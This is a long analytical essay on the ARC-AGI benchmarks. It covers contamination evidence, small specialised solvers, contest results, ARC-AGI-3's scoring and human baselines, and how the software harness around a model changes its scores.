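As one piece of evidence, the foundation cites a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during official testing: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC files, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, but the foundation's prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or the colours.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even a model that assigned ARC's ten colours to digits at random would get both of these right only once in 90 attempts. Gemini 3 must have been trained on ARC material and recognised the format from the digits alone.

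It is much less clear how Gemini 3 was exposed to that material. Chollet released the public puzzles in 2019, and people have shared programs for them and discussed them online ever since, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages. Google may have trained Gemini 3 on millions of synthetic puzzles, but this line would look the same if it had not. The line also gives no sign that the private puzzles leaked.

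Knowing the colour code also barely helps with solving a puzzle. In the invented example, a solver who thought that 3 was purple would reach the same answer. The colour names matter because a model that has learned them may also have learned common ARC rules. Researchers could estimate how much this raised its score by testing it on puzzles that people find equally hard but that look nothing like ARC grids. A large drop would suggest that much of the original score came from preparation.

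These doubts apply more to the later scores than to the foundation's claim about 2024. If training on ARC-like puzzles became common only after o3 drew attention to the test, the first jump could still reflect better reasoning. Outsiders can't be sure, because they don't know what OpenAI trained o3 on.

### A chess engine for grids

Frontier models have plenty of both preparation and general ability, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The effect of preparation is easier to see in a model with no general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, less than 2% of the size of NVARC's. Cognizant trained it from scratch on ARC data only, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. Training and testing took a little over four hours in total on one NVIDIA H100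 processor.

The researchers originally built the model to propose answers for testing a scoring function, which they wanted to use to guide an evolutionary search towards the right grid. That approach worked less well than they had hoped, and the model turned out to be more useful.

Nearly everything about the model suits grids and nothing else:

- Its vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four to mark things like the end of a row.
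- Every cell comes with its row, its column and the number of the grid it belongs to, so the model doesn't have to work out the layout from a string of digits.
- It trains on recoloured, turned, mirrored and enlarged copies of the puzzles.
- It learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.
- It answers each puzzle in several orientations, turns the answers back and compares them. Simple hand-written checks throw out any answer that breaks a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size.

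The training data included the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers. This is within the spirit of the test, since every solver sees those examples, but it means the model had practised on each puzzle's rule before answering.

A specialised program, much like a chess engine, can therefore do well on a learning test. AlphaZero's chess network accepts only a chessboard, and Cognizant's model accepts only coloured grids. Cognizant's model also reverses the expected ranking, as the chess engines did. The foundation reports that base language models, which can translate, summarise and write programs, do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. If the score measured general intelligence, a program with a vocabulary of 14 symbols would rank above them.

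The comparison with chess is imperfect because a chess engine always works with the same rules, while Cognizant's model infers each puzzle's rule from a few examples. The model is better described as a narrow learner than as a program with no learning ability. It is unclear how new the rules are. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small model from scratch in an hour and a half and observes that every concept in the public evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The test therefore mainly requires such a model to recombine familiar concepts.

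Vakde uses ARC to study how much a model can learn from about 1,000 puzzles. The shared concepts are convenient for this because they keep the necessary priors small, so he does not treat them as a flaw. He excludes programs that rely on large amounts of synthetic data, so a high score is some evidence of how efficiently a model learns, which is what Chollet originally aimed to measure.

Cognizant's 76% is a score on public puzzles, which its researchers could use to compare designs and choose the best. On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach scored about 17%, or 22% with eight models working together. Vakde's model scored 44% on the older test and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. As of September 2026, small specialised models could do well on the older test but were still weak on the newer one.

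### ARC-AGI-2 passes 85%

Larger systems had been making faster progress on ARC-AGI-2, though they were expensive. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the verified results for Gemini 3 Deep Think and for a system from the company Poetiq, which uses software to refine the answers of existing models. In 2026, Land had language models work on each puzzle separately in text, images and code. A judging model then read all the attempts together and picked an answer. The judge could choose a correct answer that most attempts had missed, which a majority vote can't do.

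| System | Puzzle set | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 contest | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq, 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |
| Land's solver, 2026 | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Fields Model, 2026 contest | Private | 91.25% | Within the contest limit |

The last row comes from the contest results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set, a target nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first among 3,543 teams. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same score and says that the program used open-source AI and had no internet access.

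The winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, and programs running offline on a small budget overtook the expensive systems in the table. Because the test puzzles were private, the programs could not simply have stored the answers, but developers could still have trained them heavily on similar puzzles. The public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had been available to study since March 2025, and NVARC had already shown that training on synthetic puzzles worked.

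Better open-source models could also account for much of the rise. They may have brought real reasoning ability to the contest, in which case the teams had less need to prepare for this particular test. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, and both fit either explanation. The winning programs are open source, so other researchers can inspect them and try them on other kinds of puzzles.

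Small models improved as well. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. NVARC had won the year before with a lower score and a model about fifty times as large. Within two years of ARC-AGI-2's release, specialised models were closing the gap that the test had opened.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that 2026 would be the puzzles' last year in an official contest and that the top score would win the grand prize. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future tests use private tasks of a different kind from any that developers can practise on.

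## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. As with the Atari games, the player has to discover how each game works. As in the General Game Playing competition, developers have never seen the games used for scoring. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its contest.

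Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. At launch, the only instructions a model received were a prompt of five short sentences, which said that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to send a move.

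In the public game cd82, one action turns a bucket and another applies paint, and the player must use both to copy a pattern in the top-left corner. Nothing on the screen explains this. A player might press a key, see the bucket turn, try the other actions, and only then guess that the pattern in the corner is a target. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

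The solver of an ARC puzzle also has to infer a rule, but starts with the evidence and a clear task. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find the evidence by exploring, work out the goal, and plan a series of moves to reach it.

### Guarding against luck and practice

In summer 2025, a contest on a preview version showed how far a program could get without understanding a game. The winner, StochasticGoose from the AI lab Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it and the runner-up as trying as many actions as they could to hit a winning combination by chance.

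In the full version, the designers allow random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They estimate this chance by mapping the positions a player can reach and the moves that connect them. Tutorial levels may be easier to win by luck. On the first level of the public game ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries, but that level makes up only 1/28 of the game's score.

The designers also check that the games differ from each other by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game has a 100-line solution and a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both, the games are probably too alike. The check is lenient, because two games that one 120-line program can solve would still count as distinct, although their solutions share about 80 lines. It should catch near copies but not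 families of similar games.

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help little. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

Developers can still train a model on synthetic games that resemble the benchmark's, and this remains the most likely route to a narrow solution. The foundation promises only to discount such preparation "to the extent possible".

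### How the score works

The score measures action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs with the number a person needs on first seeing the game. Exploratory moves and level restarts count, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes. Reasoning doesn't count because it doesn't change the game.

```
level score = min(1.15, human moves ÷ agent's moves)²
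game score  = Σ (level number × level score) ÷ Σ (level number)
```

The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. An agent that finishes three levels out of five can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across all games.

Suppose the human baseline is 20 moves on each of five levels, and an agent plays as follows.

| Level (and weight) | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
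|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns 2.25 out of 15, so it scores 15% for a game in which it finished three of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would score 23%.

The paper's formula uses five levels, but its text says every game has at least six. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, an average of just over seven. In a six-level game, the same play would score only 11%, because the weights add up to 21.

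### A new baseline in April

The foundation changed the scoring on 14 April 2026 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). In March, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and level scores were capped at 100%. Since the change, the baseline has been the median player among those who finished the level, and the cap has been 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest move count impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards. This is unfair when the baseline is an exceptionally good run. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one also could not score 100%.

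Suppose an agent uses half as many moves as the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game, and twice as many on the fifth. Under the March cap, it would score 75%. Its score under the April cap depends on whether the cap applies before or after squaring. The formula in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, so a level can earn up to 1.15², or 132%, and the agent scores 96.5%. But the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, which would mean capping after squaring and a score of 85%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an independent analysis, also treats 115% as the maximum, so the formula is probably wrong.

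The new baseline made less difference than one might expect. When an even number of people finish a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. The baseline is therefore still the second-best player on levels that only two or three people finished. ARC Prize puts the net effect of both changes at half a percentage point.

The launch scores were so low that even a switch to a more lenient scoring formula changed the models' ranking. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the original scores, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the April paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient formula cannot lower a score, so the foundation may have changed something else as well.

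### What a low score can hide

In the Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, critics complained that the squared penalty makes scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level of a five-level game in four times the baseline number of moves scores 6.25%. One that matches the baseline on the tutorial level but completes no others scores 6.7%. The second agent scores slightly higher, although it has learned very little and the first has worked out the whole game.

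Chollet replied that the designers wanted to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. They based the formula on a standard measure in robot navigation, which combines whether the robot reaches its destination with the length of its route. Another participant defended the emphasis on the number of moves by comparing a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation with one who needs ten.

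Counting moves is sensible, since mistakes often have bad consequences outside games too. But the critics are right that a single number combines how much of a game the agent finished with how efficiently it played, and readers may want to know these separately. For the public games, readers can check the replays the foundation publishes.

The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the median human's moves on a level, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. According to both the paper and Chollet, this has a negligible effect on scores, since a level that took six times the baseline would earn less than 3%. That argument is sound for a model that scores 60% but weaker for the launch models, the best of which averaged 0.50%. The limit also prevents an agent stopped on level 2 from trying level 3.

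### What people score

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one, but the models' scores measure something else. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed it, so an average tester could score far below 100%.

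Chollet defended the choice of testers in the Hacker News discussion. The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 to attend a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Many were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often compare AI with people who have PhDs. He also expected most readers of the discussion to beat the baseline. His defense answers the worry that the testers were unusually clever, but it doesn't show what an ordinary tester scored.

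One participant proposed imagining a program that picks a tester at random for each game and repeats that person's moves. Its score would be the average human score. ARC Prize does not give this average, but its data on the public games set an upper limit, because a player's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished. Testers finished every level in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. For five games that exactly ten people played, the data include how many levels each person finished.

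| Public game | Players who finished every level | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The average of the five limits is 67%. The real average is probably lower, because many people who finish a level need more moves than the baseline. It is probably lower still on the private games, which are harder.

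At launch, a critic on Hacker News estimated that a median tester would score about 27%, assuming this person solves 60% of the games and needs 1.5 times the baseline moves (0.6 × (1 ÷ 1.5)²). If the median player is the baseline, the same arithmetic gives 60%, close to the limit from the five games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but he gives no source, and the public data make this very unlikely for first-time players.

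A system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical tester. The gap between people and models at launch was still large, since even a human score of 30% would have been sixty times the best model's.

### Pictures for people, numbers for models

According to ARC Prize, people and models received the same prompt and the same list of actions, and nobody told either group that this was an ARC test. But people saw coloured pictures on a screen, while models received each screen as a grid of numbers. One participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that eyesight is itself a harness that only people get to use. He suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to read the raw data.

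Chollet joked in reply that the foundation could make the test perfectly fair by requiring robots to come to the testing centre and use the keyboard and mouse, which would be far harder for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* offers evidence that the format did not make one game impossible. A model that had scored 0% solved nearly all of that game from the same grids of numbers when it used a harness that outside researchers had built. However, the harness let the model write code to process earlier screens, and the code may have extracted some of the information that a person gets by sight.

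*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* supports the critics, arguing that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. In one run, its agent used a median of 0.77 times as many moves as humans on the public levels it cleared. It evidently planned well once it had worked out what was on the screen.

People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every move, and Chollet agreed that the foundation could fairly use general-purpose settings that keep the reasoning. These differences probably lowered the early scores, but they can't have been decisive for long, because later models did well with the same grids of numbers.

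### From 0.5% to 81% in eight months

The table follows the best-known models under the foundation's own standard conditions, on the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
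| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The November scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* has shown higher figures for several models since September because it reports the better score from two harnesses.

To get a sense of the launch score, suppose all 55 games have seven levels. An agent that matched people on the first level of eight games and completed no other levels would average about 0.5%.

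Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation rewrote its prompt to invite models to pass notes to themselves between moves, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. It also announced a cost limit for each game, because the Opus 4.8 test had exceeded its $10,000 budget. The new prompt may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because the foundation introduced it before testing any of the models involved.

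The spending limits are harder to assess. In July, ARC Prize said that its leaderboard showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, yet GPT-6 Astra's best run under the standard conditions cost $26,098. That is about $475 a game, while a human tester cost the foundation less than $20. Action efficiency doesn't measure cost, but it does affect it, since every move requires another call to the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored only 38.6% with medium reasoning, and the test cost $48,090 because the model needed more moves.

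### Equations instead of guesses

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces and found that these early models often noticed what an action did but couldn't turn this into a rule for winning. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one action turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never concluded that it should use them to copy the pattern.

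Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20 as Breakout and wasted moves. The test is meant to make prior knowledge irrelevant, but here the models' knowledge of other games made them play worse.

A model could win a level with a mistaken idea of the rules and then keep relying on it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while acting as if a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets until it ran out of chances. Narrow solutions cause the same problem for a whole benchmark, since a system can pass without learning what the benchmark is meant to test.

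The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which testers had not seen a model do before. Such equations save moves. If a game has a mirror at column 20, for example, an object at column *x* has its reflection at column 40 − *x*, so a player who wants the reflection at column 27 can work out that the object belongs at column 13. A player without the equation has to find that position by moving the object and watching its reflection. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

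GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, though that was with the other harness. Under the standard conditions, Astra scored 62.7%, which is close to the most an average tester could have scored on the five public games, and those were easier than the games Astra played.

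The notes and shorthand improved Astra's play within a game but did not improve the model itself. They last for only one game, so Astra starts the fifty-fifth game no better at learning than it was at the first. Any self-improvement that contributed to the score happened earlier, in training.

Companies have published little about that training. As The Decoder points out, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, another designer's private set of puzzle games. A model that writes equations for an unfamiliar game may be showing real learning, or it may have picked up the habit by practising on thousands of games with hidden rules.

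ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that the same move in the same position always has the same result.

### The contest winner

The contest on the fully private games encourages developers to build systems specifically for this test, an approach the official leaderboard is meant to discount. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which had entered StochasticGoose the year before, won in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

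Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes that entry, The Duck, as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code. A system like this has some general ability, unlike the small models trained only on ARC puzzles, but its developers chose the software around the model to suit these games.

The winner's score is two points higher than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored under the standard conditions, but the gap means little because the two systems played different private games. At launch, a score of 70% would have been strong evidence that a system could learn unfamiliar games without special preparation. But by December, a team with a small computing budget could reach that score by preparing for the test.

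## How the software around a model changes its score

A harness is the software that shows a model each screen of a game, stores the model's notes and sends its moves to the game. Tufa Labs won an interim prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest partly by choosing a good harness for a small model. Harnesses also affect the scores of the largest models. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 games with two harnesses, and Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

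### Between two moves

A language model doesn't remember one request when it answers the next. Anything it is to use from earlier in the game has to be in what the harness sends it. By OpenAI's account, ARC Prize's official harness did roughly the following on each turn in July 2026:

1. It added the new screen, a grid of 4,096 cells, to the record of the game.
2. If the record was longer than 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.
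3. It sent the record to the model, which reasoned privately and replied with an action and perhaps a short note.
4. It passed the action to the game, added the reply to the record and discarded the private reasoning.

Even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 screens. Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a red block follows the player only while a switch is on. If it replies with just "left", the harness keeps no record of this, and the model has to work it out again on move 13. By move 60, the harness has also dropped the screens that revealed the rule. Writing the rule in its reply would have helped, but only if the model kept copying it into new replies.

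A harness can prevent this by keeping the private reasoning, or by replacing the oldest part of the record with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. It can also save the whole record in a file that the model can search. These general memory features would be just as useful in a long programming job. By contrast, an instruction to try every key before making a plan is written for the test, and it gives the model something the developer learned by playing the games.

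Some features are hard to classify. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* can submit up to 100 moves at once, along with a small program that predicts each resulting screen, and the harness reports the first wrong prediction. This feature isn't specific to any one game, but it suits games as predictable as these. It was the only recorded change in a version whose score on hidden games rose from 5.14 to 5.65. A guard against revisiting positions also made little difference. The agent finished 52 of 97 levels with it and 50 without it.

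Developers and testers can also disagree about whether a whole harness is specific to one benchmark. Arcgentica, a harness from Symbolica AI, has one copy of a model direct several others, which play the game and report back in short summaries. It solved all three games in the preview version of ARC-AGI-3. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* on Hacker News, lairv relayed the developers' claim that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts. Both descriptions could be partly right, because delegating and summarising work are general techniques even if the prompts are full of advice about the games.

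### The Duke harness

The ARC Prize Foundation based its early case against harnesses on work it sponsored at Duke University. Alexis Fox and colleagues built a harness that saves every screen and action and lets the model write Python code to search them. The model could, for example, compare the screens before and after every use of one key and list the cells that changed. The researchers developed the harness on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the model using it solved all three in about as many moves as people need.

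The foundation then tried the harness on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress, because their performance on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments".

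These two games don't support that conclusion. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game, but it was not one of the three that the researchers worked with. By the foundation's own account, the 97.1% therefore shows that the harness transferred to an unseen game, though it failed to transfer to BP35. The foundation reports "extreme bimodal performance", but it gives scores for only these two games. The public set has 22 games besides the researchers' three, and these results are compatible with success on anywhere from one to 21 of them.

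TR87 may also have been an easy game. In its posts about Opus 4.8, ARC Prize called it one of the games on which most models make progress. The harness may therefore have supplied the one thing Opus 4.6 lacked on TR87, while BP35 required something better memory could not provide.

Later results suggest that the basic idea does transfer. ARC Prize used hidden games to test the Tufa Labs entry that won the interim prize, and likened the entry to the Duke harness. Faisal reports that in December Fox and colleagues won the foundation's prize for the best paper, out of 708 submissions, with an approach that lets a model use code to search a complete history of the game.

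The high score on TR87 reflects the intelligence of both the researchers and the model. The researchers recognised that a searchable record would help, while the model decided what to look for, wrote the code and worked out the rules. The researchers had never seen the game, so they could not have put its solution into the harness. By contrast, the foundation's program scores 100% by replaying recorded human games, so people made every decision behind that score.

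### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's complaint concerned only general memory features. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which surprised the company because the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screen images. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The company then ran the games through its newer programming interface with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other turns on compaction.

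With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, a little less than three times its 13.3% with the official harness. The official 7.8% score is for the 55 semi-private games, which are harder, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the gain. With the two settings, the model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which is consistent with the 67% ceiling calculated earlier from five of those games.

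The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If that ratio held with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, still below Opus 5. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold, so the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 is unproven.

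Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He conceded that differences between companies' settings were "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

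This is a sensible rule, and OpenAI's two settings satisfy it. Neither gives the model any information about the games, so the 38.3% measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can work out when it can build on its earlier reasoning. The official 7.8% was a narrower measure of how well the model could play while repeatedly losing that reasoning.

### NVIDIA's 100%

NVIDIA's researchers obtained much higher scores with more elaborate harnesses. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with the 13.3% ARC Prize measured on the same games with the official harness. The NVIDIA harness instructs the model to write a program that imitates the game:

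- *encode*(grid) → *z* reduces the screen to the few facts that matter.
- *predict*(*z*, action) → *z*′ works out how those facts will change after an action.

In the game with the switch, *z* might contain the positions of the player and the red block and whether the switch is on. If the program predicts that the block will move but the block stays still, the model corrects the program. Once the program predicts the game well enough, the model can search it for a winning series of moves. The scoring rules count only moves in the real game, so the model can simulate thousands of moves without lowering its score. The harness therefore lets the model replace exploration in the real game with computation.

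One of NVIDIA's experiments suggests that memory mattered more than the instructions. The baseline agent scored 41.7%. An agent with the instructions but only a plain text file for its notes scored 38.4%, and one with the same instructions and NVIDIA's full memory system scored 50.2%. The differences are fairly small for a set of 25 games, and the drop from 41.7% to 38.4% could be chance, but there is no evidence here that the instructions helped without the full memory system.

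In August, NVIDIA announced that another system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), had scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, again on the 25 public games. AVO finished all 183 levels in 6,624 moves, about 12% fewer than VISTA, an earlier harness that used the same model. It received each screen only as text.

According to the announcement's subtitle, AVO raised Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but in the text NVIDIA's researchers warn against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The 30% is ARC Prize's result on the semi-private games, at a different reasoning setting. The researchers later reworded the post to distinguish the public games from the private ones.

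| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | Public | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |

It is hard to tell whose intelligence AVO's score measures. NVIDIA first used the system to speed up low-level code for its own processors, where it ran for seven days, tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of the code. Its main features are a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck, neither of which is specific to puzzle games. This is good evidence that most of AVO is general. But NVIDIA's researchers based the part that connects AVO to the games on VISTA's design, and they could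 study all 25 games before the final run. The private games would be a much better test of how much that preparation contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra avoid most of these problems, because the foundation ran both harnesses itself on the semi-private games. By then it had dropped its original plan to report official scores without a harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended in July.

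The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it answers. ARC Prize also published results for both harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
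| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At high effort, the adapter raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. Reasoning effort made a big difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning turned off. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on each move, which more effort helps it do, while a model that keeps what it has learned has much less to work out.

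The headline of Constantin's article overstates the harness's effect. The adapter contains no solutions and, as far as ARC Prize describes it, no advice about the games. The harness alone can't explain the 99.9% score, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games with similar memory settings. Most of the difference must come from the models, whether from greater general ability or from training on similar games.

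Constantin is right, however, that comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% credits Astra with the change of harness as well as its own improvement. That comparison spread widely after the launch, and her own publication had repeated it. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives the 99.9% as evidence that the model has reached the test's ceiling. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics for Astra within days of the launch. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize had measured, stayed the same.

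Faisal's scores for two later models show a similar gap between the harnesses. For Claude Fable 5.2, he gives only the Standard score of 81.2%, but ARC Prize lists the model at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
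| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points with the Standard harness but comes third with an adapter. The adapter scores are also now too close to the maximum to distinguish these models. The remaining differences in Standard scores may partly reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, which is a real but narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

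### What counts as the tested system

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a general system should not need outside help with a new task. Many of the foundation's human testers finished the games without training, advice or tools. If a model needs a researcher to tell it how to explore, part of its score reflects the researcher's work. The official leaderboard is meant to inform the public about the models, so it should exclude that part.

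OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones customers use. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a system that hardly anyone uses.

The foundation has a strong argument against instructions written for the test but a weak one against general memory, because the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. A summary of earlier play gives a model roughly what a person would remember. An exact record that it can search with code gives it more, since few people could recall all 4,096 cells of a screen from forty moves ago. By this standard, the Provider Adapter matches the human test more closely than either the original official harness or Duke's.

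The software around a model can weaken a test as evidence of generality in two ways. Withholding memory makes some general systems fail for a reason unrelated to their ability to learn, and allowing instructions written for the test's games lets more narrow systems pass. Both lower the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is how many times more likely a general system is to pass than a narrow one.

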